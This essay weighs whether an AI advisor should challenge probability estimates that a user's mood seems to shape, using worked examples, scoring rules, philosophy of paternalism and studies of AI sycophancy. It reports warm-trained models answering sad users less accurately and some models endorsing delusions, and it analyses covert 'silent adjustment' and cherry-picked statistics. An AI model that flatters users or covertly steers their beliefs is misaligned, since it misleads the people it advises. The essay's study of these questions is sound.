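# Should AI Advisors Correct Probability Judgments Shaped by a User's Mood?

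## Moods, probability estimates and what an assistant can do about them

People who ask an AI assistant for advice about their own lives often estimate how likely something is, and some are sad, anxious, angry or elated when they do. Should the assistant challenge or adjust an estimate that seems to reflect the person's mood rather than the evidence? Suppose an accountant who has just lost a job writes to an assistant late at night, clearly feeling low. The accountant puts the chance of still being out of work in a year at 90% and asks whether to cash out a pension.

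The opposite case is a founder, elated because a first large customer has just signed, who gives a new company a 95% chance of success and asks whether to put the family savings into it. An assistant that challenged the accountant but applauded the founder would be cheering people up with little regard for accuracy.

Neither request is unusual. Anthropic's *How people ask Claude for personal guidance* (2026) drew on a sample of a million conversations with Claude, the company's assistant, and classed roughly 6% as requests for personal guidance. Of those, 26% concerned work and careers and 11% personal finance. In a later Anthropic usage report (2026), conversations shifted towards emotional support and investment advice at weekends, when people also talked most about starting a business, though neither study measured users' moods.

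### What a probability estimate claims

A probability judgment is a statement of how likely the speaker thinks an event is, from 0 (impossible) to 1 (certain). The accountant's 90% is hard to refute because, even if a job turns up in March, the accountant can fairly reply that 90% allowed for that possibility.

A long run of estimates is easier to check than a single one. Calibration is the match between stated probabilities and how often the events happen. About nine in ten of the things a well-calibrated person calls 90% likely come true. The US Weather Bureau was checking its forecasters' calibration by the middle of the last century. *Verification of Forecasts Expressed in Terms of Probability* (Brier, 1950) tabulates a series of 85 rain forecasts. Rain fell on only about half of the occasions when the forecasters had put the chance at 80% or more.

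Calibration is not the whole of good judgment. An assistant that met every laid-off worker with the same national average might be perfectly calibrated and would tell none of them anything about their own case. Brier therefore proposed a single score that takes in both calibration and the ability to tell one case from another. In the form now usual, which Kolassa, in *The Brier score and its decomposition*, sets out, the score for one forecast is (f − o)², where f is the stated probability and o is 1 if the event happens and 0 if it does not. Zero is perfect, 1 is the worst possible, and lower is better. (Brier's own version adds up the squared errors for the event and for its absence, so its figures come out twice as large.)

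Suppose that the accountant's true chance of being out of work in a year is 30%. The scores then look like this:

| Forecast | Score if still out of work | Score if back in work | Expected score |
|---|---|---|---|
| 90% | 0.01 | 0.81 | 0.57 |
| 30% | 0.49 | 0.09 | 0.21 |

The expected score weights each outcome by its true chance p, which gives p(1 − f)² + (1 − p)f². This equals p(1 − p) + (f − p)². In the accountant's expected score of 0.57, the first term is 0.21. It comes from uncertainty about the outcome, and no forecaster can get an expected score below it without knowing more. The remaining 0.36 comes from the accountant's error and is the square of the gap between 0.9 and 0.3. If the true chance for the founder's company were 50%, a forecast of 95% would have an expected score of about 0.45, compared with 0.25 for the accurate forecast.

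When the error is squared, forecasters always minimize their expected penalty by reporting the probability they believe, which is why statisticians call this a proper score. If the score were the plain distance between forecast and outcome, someone who believed in a 30% chance would do best by announcing 0%, with an expected penalty of 0.30 against 0.42 for announcing 30%.

A single case cannot show which forecast was better. If the accountant does stay out of work, the 90% forecast scores far better in the table than the 30% one, even though we assumed it was worse.

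The obvious starting point for a figure like 30% is a base rate, meaning how often the outcome occurs among comparable cases. According to the Bureau of Labor Statistics' *Displaced Workers Summary* (2026), 65.3% of Americans in management, professional and related occupations who lost long-held jobs between 2023 and 2025 were working again in January 2026. The other 35% or so include people who had stopped looking. These workers had lost their jobs anywhere from a few weeks to three years before the survey, so the figure is not a one-year rate. Across all occupations, the share back in work was 72.9% for those aged 25 to 54 but 57.3% for those aged 55 to 64. The trend may also be unfavorable for the accountant, since the Minneapolis Fed's *Are Americans still looking?* (2026) found that graduates remain underrepresented among people unemployed for six months or more, but by a shrinking margin.

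The 30% figure is convenient for the arithmetic and roughly in line with the statistics, but nobody knows the accountant's true chance. Forty applications without an interview, or a town with only two accounting firms, would be good reasons for an estimate well above 30%.

### Feelings that carry information and feelings that do not

Psychologists usually distinguish moods from emotions. *Emotion and Decision Making* (Lerner, Li and colleagues, 2014) defines a mood as a diffuse feeling that lasts and needs no particular trigger, and an emotion as a coordinated reaction to an event, with bodily changes and an urge to act. The accountant may be in a low mood all week and feel sudden fear on opening the bank statement.

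A more useful distinction for judging an estimate is between integral emotions, which are caused by the matter being judged, and incidental emotions, which come from something unrelated. When someone estimates their chances of finding a job, dread of another interview is integral, and it may carry information because it may reflect how the last five interviews went. Gloom from a bad night's sleep or a quarrel with a sister is incidental and carries no information about those chances. Lerner and colleagues therefore treat integral feeling as a defensible input to a decision and incidental feeling as irrelevant.

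The line between integral feelings and background mood is less clear than this suggests. Integral feelings can also mislead. People afraid of flying sometimes drive instead, though driving the same distance is far more likely to kill them. Grief over the lost job is also hard to classify, because it is about the accountant's situation but its intensity is poor evidence of how many firms are hiring. And the two kinds of feeling seldom occur separately. Västfjäll, Slovic and colleagues (2016) point out in *The Arithmetic of Emotion* that people are always in some affective state, and argue that background mood and the reaction to the thing itself merge into one overall feeling. The accountant at midnight can't tell how much of the heaviness comes from each.

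A mood-driven estimate is a stated probability that would have been noticeably different if the person had been in a neutral mood with the same evidence. The assistant cannot observe what that other estimate would have been, because it meets the accountant only once, in one mood.

### Probabilities and preferences

The accountant's question about the pension depends on how likely a long spell without work is and how bad it would be. Standard decision theory treats these separately, as a probability and a utility (a measure of how much the person wants or minds an outcome), and combines them only at the end.

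Two laid-off accountants might both accept the 30% estimate but act on it differently. One has a working spouse and a year's savings. The other has a mortgage, no savings, and a deep fear of losing the house that goes back to a childhood eviction. The second might cash out the pension at 30%, or even at 15%, without being wrong about any fact. Evidence such as employment statistics can correct a mistaken probability but not an unusual preference, which is still the person's own.

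Philosophers draw a similar line in asking when it is legitimate to interfere with people for their own good. The Stanford Encyclopedia of Philosophy's *Paternalism* describes a "weak" paternalist as someone who would interfere over mistakes about facts but never over mistakes about values.

Mood may affect people's preferences as well as their probability estimates. In experiments that Lerner and colleagues describe, the typical sad participant accepted 13% to 34% less money than the typical participant in a neutral state to get it immediately instead of waiting three months. This difference reflects patience, not probability judgment, and the choice closely resembles cashing out a pension. An assistant could persuade the accountant to lower the estimate from 90% to 30% and still leave any impatience caused by sadness unchanged.

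### Five possible replies

The simplest course is for the assistant to take the 90% as given and work out what follows from it: "If you expect a year without pay, it would help to list what you can live on and in what order. The pension should probably come last, because cashing it out early can mean tax and penalties." This may be good advice. It becomes sycophancy, the tendency of AI systems to put agreeing with or flattering users ahead of accuracy, only if the assistant endorses the number.

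An evidence-only answer gives base rates and reasons that bear on the event and leaves out the user's feelings: "In a recent US survey, about 65% of managers and professionals who had lost long-held jobs in the previous three years were working again. Your own odds depend on your age, your area and how your applications are going. I would not cash out a pension based on a 90% estimate." The assistant disagrees with the accountant here, but it would write the same thing to a cheerful user who sent the same facts.

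In guided re-estimation, the assistant asks questions and the user revises the estimate. It might ask the accountant, "What makes it 90% and not 60%? Of the people who were laid off with you, how many have found something? If a friend with your CV asked you for the odds, what would you say?" The accountant may end at 40%, or may return to 90% with better reasons than before.

Flagging means telling the user that mood may be shaping the estimate: "You sound very low tonight, and that can make the future look worse than it is. Could the 90% be partly that? The pension will still be there in the morning." This is the only one of the five replies in which the assistant comments on the accountant's state of mind, so it is the only one in which the assistant could misdescribe it to the accountant.

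The remaining possibility is silent adjustment, in which the assistant changes the number, or the advice based on it, because of the user's apparent mood and does not say so. The assistant might tell the accountant, "Leave the pension alone. Plan for four or five months without pay and look at it again in spring." Nothing in this advice is false or odd, but the assistant has replaced the accountant's 90% with a lower figure of its own, and the advice makes sense only on that figure. The accountant has no way of knowing this and so cannot object.

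An assistant can also adjust silently while appearing to give an evidence-only answer. In the employment survey, the re-employment rate was 72.9% for people in mid-career and 57.3% for people approaching retirement. Among those who moved from one full-time job to another and reported their old pay, only about half were earning as much as before. An assistant that chose only the most encouraging of these figures because the user sounded sad would be adjusting silently, even though the statistics were true. A fair test is whether it would have chosen the same figures for the founder.

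### Three positions and four questions

Three ideas from ethics recur in arguments over these replies. Autonomy is a person's standing to form beliefs and make decisions by their own reasoning. Paternalism is interfering with or managing someone's choices or beliefs for their own good without their consent. Manipulation is harder to define, but it usually means influence that works neither by force nor by giving reasons. One prominent account in the Stanford Encyclopedia of Philosophy's *The Ethics of Manipulation* (2018) identifies it with hidden influence.

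Consent is already a delicate matter in the accountant's case, because the accountant asked about a pension and did not invite a challenge to a probability estimate, as someone does by writing "does 90% sound right to you?"

One position is that the assistant should correct the estimate, because advice based on a wrong number is bad advice. A second is that the assistant should leave the estimate to the user, because it is the user's life and the user usually knows more about it than a few typed lines convey. A third is that the assistant should help the user re-estimate, much as a therapist would, so that any new figure is the user's own. The evidence-only answer does not fit neatly into any of these positions, since supporters of the first can regard it as a gentle correction and supporters of the second can regard it as information that any adult may want.

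The most basic disagreement is over whether mood distorts probability estimates at all, and in which direction. Pham, in *Emotion and Rationality*, concludes from a review of experiments that people often mistake incidental feelings for reactions to the matter at hand, and that their beliefs shift to fit. This does not settle how large the effect is on a number like the accountant's. A second question is whether an assistant can detect the distortion. It has some text and perhaps the time of day, and a despondent person with good prospects could write the same words as a clear-headed person with bad ones. A third is when correction becomes manipulation. This concern is strongest when the assistant adjusts estimates silently, but it also applies to the choice of statistics.

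Even a well-meant correction may not work, depending on how people respond to it. In *People prefer AI to human advice in multi-turn conversations* (Maier, Wong and colleagues, 2026), participants discussed a charitable donation with a chatbot, another person or nobody. Participants judged the chatbot more rational, trustworthy and convincing than the human adviser, but donations did not differ across the three groups.

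## The case for correcting the estimate

People who ask for advice usually want to decide well by their own standards, and a wrong probability can lead them to a choice they would reject by those standards. Suppose cashing out the pension now would cost the accountant $15,000 in tax, penalties and lost growth, while a year without work or the pension money would cost $30,000, mostly in expensive borrowing. Both figures are the accountant's own and take worry into account. If p is the chance of still being out of work in a year, leaving the pension alone has an expected cost of p × $30,000. Cashing it out makes sense only if that is more than $15,000, which means p must be above 50%.

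The accountant wants the same thing whether the probability is 90% or 30%, but the better choice changes. At 90%, leaving the pension alone has an expected cost of $27,000, so cashing it out for $15,000 looks cheap. At 30%, the expected cost is $9,000, and cashing out means paying $15,000 to avoid it.

The founder's case works the same way in the other direction. If success would add $80,000 to savings of $100,000 and failure would wipe them out, the investment breaks even at a chance of success of about 56%. It has an expected gain of $71,000 at the founder's estimate of 95%, but an expected loss of $10,000 if the true chance is 50%.

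Sometimes a correction wouldn't change the decision. The accountant who has no savings and fears losing the house might put the cost of a year without the money at $150,000, in which case cashing out makes sense at any chance above 10%. People who favor correction can therefore say that they leave the user's values alone and dispute a factual estimate only when the decision depends on it.

### Honesty and silence

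Suppose the accountant asks a friend who works in recruitment the same question. The friend thinks 90% is far too high but answers only the part about the pension. The friend hasn't lied, but the accountant would have good reason to feel let down on finding out. People expect someone who agrees to advise on a decision to mention a likely mistake in it.

*Science communication paternalism and spillovers* (2025) quotes a general rule of this kind that the philosopher Alvin Goldman stated in 1991. If only knowledge and true belief are at stake, anyone who controls the evidence on a question should give the person deciding it all the relevant evidence they can pass on with almost no effort or expense. Goldman argued that the rule has exceptions, but it fits an assistant well as a default, since repeating the re-employment figures takes one sentence.

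The assistant can honestly say that the accountant's figure is much higher than the survey suggests, but not that the true chance is 30%.

Even if the assistant says nothing about the accountant's estimate, it can't answer yes or no to cashing out without judging whether the chance is above 50%, given the figures above. If it says yes, it has relied on the 90% estimate, while a no relies on a lower number and is a silent adjustment if the assistant doesn't disclose that number. The only way to avoid taking a view is to give just the break-even point, telling the accountant to cash out if they think the chance is above 50% and not otherwise. This endorses no estimate, but it amounts to an instruction to cash out for someone who already believes the chance is 90%.

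In *Debiasing through Law*, the legal scholars Jolls and Sunstein (2005) argue that for governments there is "usually no neutral way to present information", because every choice of presentation affects how people see the facts. This does not quite show that silence is endorsement, which also depends on what people infer when an adviser leaves a number unchallenged. An accountant who receives a careful twelve-month budget for life without a salary could reasonably conclude that the assistant found the 90% believable. The inference would be weaker if the budget opened with "taking your 90% as given".

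### The defense of epistemic paternalism

An unrequested correction can be epistemic paternalism, which means shaping what someone believes or how they inquire, without consulting them, so that they believe more accurately. Some philosophers, including Goldman, accept the label and defend the practice. *Epistemic Paternalism* (Bernal and Axtell, 2020) recounts his main examples, which were courts that keep a defendant's past crimes from the jury and scientists who run blinded experiments. Both withhold information because people would judge worse if they had it. Goldman thought it could be good to protect jurors and scientists, and sometimes others, from their own "folly", but he added that much depends on who controls the information, how much power they have, how far the control reaches and what rights citizens hold against it.

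Telling the accountant about re-employment rates is milder than anything in Goldman's examples, because it adds evidence, while a judge who excludes a criminal record removes it. If withholding evidence is sometimes justified, volunteering a statistic should be easier to justify. But volunteering information can still count as interference. In *Knowing and Not-knowing for your own good*, a critique of epistemic paternalism, Bullock includes cases where the information is unwanted, such as test results that a patient has asked not to hear.

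People may not ask to be corrected when they need it. Ahlstrom-Vij (2013) argues in *Epistemic Paternalism* that people stubbornly overestimate their own powers of reasoning. They can see why others should take advice and use reasoning aids, but tend not to see why they should do so themselves. If this is true, an accountant who is sure of the 90% will seldom ask whether it sounds right, and an assistant that waits to be asked will stay silent in many of the cases where a correction would help most.

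Ahlstrom-Vij sets two conditions for justified interference. The first puts the burden of proof on whoever interferes. Bullock, drawing on Goldman and Ahlstrom-Vij, states this requirement as having good reason to think that the person will end up epistemically better off. The second, an alignment condition, requires that any reasons unrelated to accuracy also favor the interference, or at least not count against it. Ahlstrom-Vij prefers this to weighing accuracy against other goods because it is often unclear how to compare them.

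The accountant's case seems at first to meet the alignment condition, since financial and accuracy reasons both favor correction. Bullock objects that a person's claim to decide whether others may interfere with them at all always counts against correction. On that view, hardly any correction of a competent adult would meet the condition.

Bullock also thinks the condition is too strict, and discusses an example close to this report's question. Daphne believes she may have as much as a one in four chance of having a child with Tay-Sachs disease, a fatal inherited disorder. Her doctor has a genetic test result that rules this out. Daphne, now pregnant, has decided she no longer wants the result, and she grows more anxious as the months pass. Under the alignment condition, the doctor may not tell her, because doing so would override her wishes. Bullock's intuition is that the benefits of telling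 her most likely outweigh the harm. So even a critic of epistemic paternalism would correct Daphne's pessimistic probability against her wishes. This case differs from the assistant's because the doctor has Daphne's own test result, while the assistant has only a survey of other people.

Bullock's main argument is a dilemma about why accuracy matters. If it matters because it makes people's lives go better, then anyone who defends correction must also allow deception when a false belief would make a life go better. Bullock cites research that links inflated self-regard with self-esteem and achievement. An assistant following this reasoning might leave the founder's 95% uncorrected, or give the accountant false reassurance. Accuracy might instead be valuable in itself, but Bullock doubts that this value is great enough to justify correction. In Bullock's example, someone secretly plays physics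 lectures to a sleeper who has no interest in physics, and the sleeper has a right to complain despite learning quantum mechanics.

A defender of correction can answer that the accountant and the founder are awake, have asked for advice and are about to risk their savings on an estimate. Making it accurate serves an aim they have already stated. This seems a good answer, but it narrows the position. A user who remarks "I'll probably never work again" while asking for help with a cover letter isn't risking anything on that estimate, so this argument gives the assistant much less reason to dispute it.

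### Debiasing instead of blocking

Jolls and Sunstein distinguish two ways lawmakers can respond when people misjudge a risk. Lawmakers can insulate outcomes from the mistake, for example by banning a product that consumers wrongly think is safe, or they can try to reduce the mistake and leave the choice open, which Jolls and Sunstein call debiasing. The two often prefer debiasing because it respects differences in what people want, allows for the possibility that lawmakers are wrong, and usually places little burden on people who already judged the risk correctly. An assistant would be insulating if it refused to discuss early withdrawal with anyone who sounded upset, and debiasing if it questioned the 90% estimate and then explained how to withdraw the money.

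Whether debiasing works depends heavily on the method. In experiments that Jolls and Sunstein describe, people assigned to the plaintiff's side of a lawsuit gave far higher odds of a plaintiff's victory than people assigned to the defense, though both read the same information. The gap closed when the experimenters made them consider the weaknesses of their own case. Other researchers similarly asked people who were too optimistic about their personal risks to consider risk factors and reasons things might go badly, but this failed to correct their optimism. Giving people accurate averages may also fail, because an optimist can accept the average and still expect to do better.

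Jolls and Sunstein therefore suggest true stories of particular people who came to harm, which tend to move people more than statistics do. For the founder, this might be an account of a similar company that signed a large first customer and folded within two years. But a vivid story can overshoot and turn an optimist into a pessimist, or mislead someone whose estimate was sound. They recommend modest, truthful accounts over worst cases, and they ask that officials use only methods they could defend openly to the people affected. Such methods overlap with nudges, which change how facts are presented without removing options. Jolls and Sunstein also mention cooling-off periods before important decisions, which burden clear-headed people little, so the accountant could wait a week.

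They would also leave a bias alone when it does little damage, when people can correct it themselves, or when another bias cancels it out. They warn that officials who try to correct others have biases of their own.

### Warm models and wrong answers

The corresponding weakness in AI models is sycophancy. Developers have rules against it, but users often like agreeable assistants, and some attempts to make models friendlier have made it worse. In *Training language models to be warm can reduce accuracy and increase sycophancy*, Ibrahim, Hafner and Rocher (2026) tested the effect of training for warmth on five models: Llama-8b, Mistral-Small, Qwen-32b, Llama-70b and GPT-4o. They collected 1,617 real conversations with ChatGPT and had GPT-4o rewrite the replies with more empathy and validation but the same content. They then fine-tuned each model by continuing its training on the rewritten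 replies.

The researchers tested the original and warm versions of each model on questions from four standard tests, covering trivia, common misconceptions, conspiracy theories and medical knowledge. They then added to the questions statements about the user's feelings, remarks about the user's relationship with the model, or a wrong answer the user claimed to believe. They evaluated more than 400,000 responses in all, according to the University of Oxford's *Friendly AI chatbots make more mistakes*.

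The original models got between 4% and 35% of answers wrong, depending on the test. The warm versions did worse on all four, by 8.6 percentage points on medical questions, 8.4 on misconceptions, 5.4 on conspiracy theories and 4.9 on trivia. The gap also varied with what the user had added to the question:

| What the user's message contained | Extra errors by warm models (percentage points) |
|---|---|
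| The plain question | 7.43 |
| An expression of emotion (sadness, anger or happiness) | 8.87 |
| An expression of sadness | 11.9 |
| Admiration for or deference to the model | 5.24 |
| A false belief | 11 |
| A false belief and an expression of emotion | 12.1 |

The figures come from several statistical models, so small differences between rows mean little. But sadness made the gap 60% larger than it was on plain questions, while anger and happiness made no significant difference.

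To test whether warmth, rather than fine-tuning itself, caused the extra errors, Ibrahim and colleagues trained three of the five models (Qwen-32b, Llama-70b and GPT-4o) on the same conversations rewritten in a cold style, direct and emotionally neutral. The cold models' error rates ranged from 3 points above the originals' to 13 points below. The warm models did about as well as the originals on tests of general knowledge and mathematics, except that the smallest did worse on general knowledge, so most had not become less capable in general. Their replies were shorter, but adjusting for length reduced the average gap in error rates only to 6.99 points. Instructing a model to be warm, without retraining it, had similar but weaker and less consistent effects.

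In one of the paper's examples, a user who has been feeling down about everything asks whether the Earth is flat and says they think it is. The user's sadness has no bearing on the shape of the Earth. An assistant that answers such questions less accurately when the user is sad is a poor check on a sad user's estimates. The study gives less reason to worry about the founder, because although warm models were less accurate in general, the researchers found no clear additional loss of accuracy when users were happy.

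The four main tests used questions whose answers the researchers could check. None asked for a forecast about the user's own life, like the accountant's 90% estimate, which can't be checked yet. Ibrahim and colleagues report early evidence that warm models also affirm users too readily in personal-advice scenarios, but only as a supplementary finding. The models tested are older than today's (the GPT-4o version dates from August 2024), and commercial developers may use more sophisticated training.

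*Lost in Delusion* (Aquilina, Nihalani et al., 2026) reports a more extreme form of the failure. The study simulated 4,200 conversations between six models and invented users in growing distress. Some of these users also held a delusion, such as a belief in a spiritual mission. GPT-5.5 and Claude Haiku 4.5 endorsed the delusion to some degree in fewer than 5% of their replies. Llama-3.3-70B did so in 41%, and three smaller open models in 53% to 61%. When prompted to assess the user's distress, the models recognized it about equally well whether or not the user was deluded. But once the conversation turned to self-harm, one of the small models, OLMo-3-7B, directed deluded users to help in 8.3% of its replies, compared with 37.2% for users who were distressed but not deluded.

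Aquilina and colleagues suggest that each premise a model leaves unchallenged makes a later challenge harder, and they call the accumulation "narrative debt". The study gives little support for extending this idea to the accountant, whose 90% could become the basis for a budget, then a pension withdrawal, then a decision to stop applying. In conversations without a delusion, long runs of accepted premises went with slightly more referrals to help, not fewer. The two strongest models also had a low failure rate, which shows that the failure is avoidable.

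### Accuracy without comment on mood

Someone could accept all these findings and still argue that they support being accurate in general, not commenting on a user's mood. The warm models erred by giving wrong answers, and the cold models gave better ones without being trained to diagnose anyone's feelings. The remedies Aquilina and colleagues tried also support this argument. Prompting the four weaker models to assess the user's distress before replying did not make them endorse delusions less, but prompting them to assess the belief and to plan a response to it did.

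These two studies support an evidence-only answer, so to that extent the objection succeeds. Flagging the mood needs a separate argument, and the best one starts from the optimist who accepts the average but expects to be the exception. The accountant may likewise accept the survey but expect to do worse, thinking, "65% of people like me found work, but I won't." The survey can't settle whether that is right, because the accountant may have private reasons for pessimism. A remark about mood is directly relevant, because it gives the accountant a reason to distrust the feeling of being a special case. But the assistant still needs grounds for thinking that mood is affecting the estimate. The gap between 90% and the survey figure isn't enough, because forty unanswered applications could produce the same gap.

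## The case for leaving the estimate to the user

The accountant knows about the forty unanswered applications, while the assistant learns of them only if the accountant mentions them. John Stuart Mill, the nineteenth-century English philosopher, rested much of his defense of individual liberty on this kind of difference in knowledge. He thought that even the most ordinary person knows far more about their own feelings and circumstances than anyone else can, and cares far more about how their life turns out. Outsiders who overrule that person must rely on general presumptions. Mill argued that these may be false, and that outsiders are as likely as not to misapply the true ones.

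A re-employment rate is a general presumption of this kind, and it may not predict well whether a 58-year-old in a small town will find work.

But Mill's conclusion is milder than his premises suggest, because he opposed compulsion, not advice. He allowed people to press considerations even on someone who hadn't asked for them, as long as that person made the final decision. He also approved of a law requiring warning labels on poisons, because he thought no buyer could wish not to know what was in the bottle. An evidence-only answer works much like such a label, so under Mill's argument the advisor can challenge the accountant's estimate as long as the accountant still decides about the pension. People do sometimes wish not to know, as Bullock's Daphne did when she refused her genetic test result, but the accountant has given no sign of that.

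### Does low mood make a choice less voluntary?

Mill thought that if someone is about to step onto a bridge that may be unsafe, others should warn them and then let them choose. He made an exception that bears directly on mood, for anyone who is a child, delirious, or too excited or absorbed to reflect properly.

The American philosopher Joel Feinberg built a fuller theory around such exceptions. Arneson sets out its central distinction in *Joel Feinberg and the Justification of Hard Paternalism*. Hard paternalists would protect competent adults even from the results of fully voluntary choices, a position Feinberg rejected. Soft paternalists intervene only when a choice is substantially nonvoluntary, though a definition quoted in *A Restriction Maybe, but is it Paternalism?* (2007) also lets them intervene temporarily to find out whether it is voluntary.

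Feinberg treats voluntariness as a matter of degree. Coercion, haste, bad reasoning, a factual mistake that matters to the decision, and an emotional state unsuited to clear thinking all reduce it. In his view, others should respect a choice that is "voluntary enough", and the larger and less reversible the possible harm, the more voluntary the choice must be.

If the 90% is mood-driven, the accountant's decision to cash out the pension does badly on this test. It rests on a factual mistake, the accountant may be in no state to think clearly, and the $15,000 will be hard to get back. So a leading opponent of paternalism would have little objection to correcting the estimate when a lot depends on it. Under his theory, the assistant could at least ask a question or suggest waiting until morning.

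Defenders of the user can reply that low mood alone doesn't show that a choice is less than voluntary. Sad people can reason well, and clinicians do not treat even a diagnosis of depression as proof that a patient cannot decide. If ordinary sadness were enough to make a choice less than voluntary, hardly anyone could make a voluntary decision in the month after a layoff or a divorce, when people often face large ones. The assistant also can't treat the 90% estimate as proof of impairment. Feinberg (1971) points out in *Legal Paternalism* that perfectly rational people can hold beliefs that other rational people find unreasonable, so one such belief is weak evidence of general irrationality. It would be circular to infer from the estimate that mood had impaired the accountant's judgment, and then to dismiss the estimate because of that impairment.

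Arneson also questions Feinberg's claim that nonvoluntary choices are the choices "of no one at all". A tendency to decide impulsively can be part of someone's settled character. Similarly, a person who has worried about money since childhood may see worrying as their way of being careful, and would not accept that their rare carefree days show what they really think.

Even so, Arneson thinks that an absolute rule against paternalism is "fanaticism". A seat-belt law and a theocracy both interfere with people for their own good, but the theocracy interferes far more. Arneson sees no reason to rule out slight interference when the person has a great deal to lose. An AI advisor that adds one sentence about re-employment rates interferes less than a seat-belt law does.

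### Persuasion that shows distrust

In *Rational Persuasion as Paternalism*, Tsai (2014) argues that giving someone reasons can be paternalistic when the speaker does it out of distrust in the person's ability to judge, conveys that distrust, and intrudes on something that is the person's own business. On this view, an assistant that only offers reasons can be paternalistic, even though the accountant is free to ignore them.

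Suppose two assistants send the accountant the same sentence about re-employment rates. One sends it to everybody who asks about cashing out a pension, while the other sends it only to people who sound upset, because its developers doubt that upset people can judge their own prospects. On Tsai's account, only the second is open to the charge of paternalism, especially if the doubt shows. Flagging almost always shows it, and users' dislike of such condescension contributed to the backlash against OpenAI's GPT-5.2 Instant.

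*Rational Persuasion, Paternalism, and Respect*, a comment on Tsai, accepts that offering reasons can be disrespectful but disagrees with Tsai about why, arguing that objectionable persuasion goes against the person's will. On this view, the accountant's wishes would be decisive. Someone who asks whether to cash out a pension probably wants to hear about a serious mistake, while someone who writes "please don't argue with me about the odds" does not. Bondy (2024) argues that if rational persuasion is paternalistic at all, it is epistemically paternalistic. If so, it would have to meet the burden of proof that Ahlstrom-Vij places on anyone who interferes.

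An assistant's silence can also show distrust of the user. In *The Ethics of Persuasion*, Galley (2026) describes persuasion on moral questions as an essential way of recognizing other people as rational agents. If the same is true of factual questions, an assistant that withholds its disagreement from the accountant out of pity is treating a sad person as unable to cope with an argument.

### Answering people and managing them

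A useful reply can still be insulting. *Freedom and Resentment*, Strawson's lecture on blame and free will, contrasts two ways of regarding another person. In ordinary relationships, people argue with each other, take offense, feel grateful and forgive. Someone who takes what Strawson called the "objective attitude" sees the other person as something to manage, treat, cure or train. It can include pity and even some kinds of love, but Strawson thought that someone who takes only this attitude toward a person cannot reason with them and can at most pretend to.

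Strawson lists remarks that encourage people to take this attitude, among them "He wasn't himself" and "He has been under very great strain recently". People usually say such things to excuse someone, as when the accountant snaps at a friend and the friend generously says "you weren't yourself". But if the accountant says that no firm in town is hiring and the friend replies "you're not yourself tonight", the friend hasn't addressed whether any firms are hiring.

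The best reply comes from Strawson's own lecture. He said that the two attitudes are deeply opposed but "not altogether exclusive of each other". People can look at normal adults objectively for a while, he thought, for instance for relief from the strains of involvement. A friend can tell the accountant to get some sleep and then argue about the job market. An assistant can likewise mention mood without disrespect if it also answers the estimate on its merits. But Strawson thought that people can't keep up the objective attitude towards normal adults for long, because they are human. Software has no such limit, so a developer could build an assistant that treated every gloomy forecast as a symptom.

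*Situating Vulnerability* (Xu, Ji and colleagues, 2026), a proposed ethical framework for humanlike AI systems, addresses this danger. It recommends that systems take a user's description of their own situation "as evidence rather than as symptom" and infer no more about the user than the reply requires. But it also recommends putting accuracy before agreement when a conversation may distort someone's beliefs. An assistant that followed all of this advice would take the accountant's description of the job search seriously and still say that 90% looks high.

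The philosopher Miranda Fricker describes a more specific wrong, testimonial injustice, in which a hearer gives someone's word too little credit because of prejudice. In one of her examples, from the film *The Talented Mr. Ripley*, Marge Sherwood rightly suspects Ripley of killing her partner, but the partner's father dismisses her by contrasting female intuition with facts. An assistant could wrong the accountant in a similar way. If the accountant writes that local firms have stopped interviewing anyone over fifty, and the assistant attributes this to gloom, it discards evidence it had no good reason to doubt.

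Fricker's charge requires prejudice, though, and people can lose credibility for other reasons. A court may reasonably give less weight to what an exhausted witness says about small details. If sad people's forecasts are less accurate, an assistant that relies on them a little less isn't prejudiced. The kind of claim also matters, because the accountant is the best available witness to the forty applications but has no such standing on next year's job market, which nobody can have witnessed.

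### What the cause of a belief can show

Even if the assistant somehow knew that low mood had produced the 90%, it wouldn't follow that the figure was wrong. Rejecting a claim because of how someone came to believe it is the genetic fallacy. For example, a passenger who panics on a train may become convinced that the stove at home is on. Panic is an unreliable way to find out, but the stove could still be on.

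The reply is that evidence about a belief's cause can lower confidence in the belief without refuting it. As an invented example, suppose 30% of unemployed people will still be out of work in a year. Of those, 80% give an adviser a bleak forecast, as do 40% of the people who will find work. Out of 1,000 people, 240 would give a bleak forecast that comes true and 280 would give one that does not. An adviser who hears a bleak forecast should therefore raise the estimate from 30% to about 46%.

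Now suppose that, among people in a low mood, 90% of those who will stay out of work make bleak forecasts, as do 75% of those who will not. The same forecast then raises the estimate only to about 34%. Learning that the speaker is in a low mood has properly reduced the weight given to their forecast.

This reasoning doesn't justify an estimate below the base rate. If low mood made everyone equally bleak, the forecast would carry no information and the estimate would stay at 30%, so an assistant that responds to gloom with extra optimism is making a mistake too. Low mood might even justify a higher estimate if it also leads people to apply for fewer jobs.

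The assistant does not know the real figures for people like the accountant, and it may have misread the accountant's mood. Its own estimate is also shaped by influences that could bias it. Ibrahim and colleagues' warm models made extra errors with sad users, which is a reason to trust such a model's reassurance less but does not make the reassurance false. The accountant and the assistant would have to compare their reasons to find out which estimate is better.

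### Mood as a summary of recent outcomes

Eldar, Rutledge and colleagues (2016) give a reason to think that mood is sometimes a good guide to probability, contrary to the assumption so far. In *Mood as Representation of Momentum*, they propose that mood reflects whether recent outcomes have been better or worse than expected. In a gambling task they review, people's happiness depended on whether results beat their expectations, not on how much they had won in total. A smartphone version with 18,420 participants gave the same result.

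Mood then affects how good or bad the next outcome seems. Eldar and colleagues give the example of an animal looking for fruit after heavy rain has made every tree more productive. Learning about each tree separately would take the animal a long time. But several pleasant surprises in a row improve its mood, which makes the next fruit seem better than it is, so the animal raises its expectations of the remaining trees faster. Similarly, as winter approaches, a run of bad surprises worsens its mood and makes it lower its expectations faster.

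A toy calculation, much simpler than their model, shows how this could help a job seeker and how it could mislead one. Suppose the accountant expects 30% of applications to lead to an interview, but the market has weakened and the true rate is now 10%. After each batch of applications, the accountant moves the expected rate halfway to the rate that the batch seemed to show. In the last column, disappointment also lowers the accountant's mood, which makes the next batch seem worse than it was. (Mood is the average of its previous value and the latest surprise, and half of it carries over into how the next batch looks.)

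| Batches of applications | Expected interview rate, no effect of mood | Expected interview rate, with mood |
|---|---|---|
| 0 | 30% | 30% |
| 1 | 20% | 20% |
| 2 | 15% | 12.5% |
| 3 | 12.5% | 8.1% |
| 4 | 11.3% | 6.4% |

The low mood brings the accountant's estimate closer to the truth after two batches but makes it too pessimistic after four, because by then the mood has outlasted the change that caused it. Eldar and colleagues say that moods are most useful when they last only until expectations have caught up. A low mood that is too intense or lasts too long makes ordinary results look like new disappointments, which lower the mood further.

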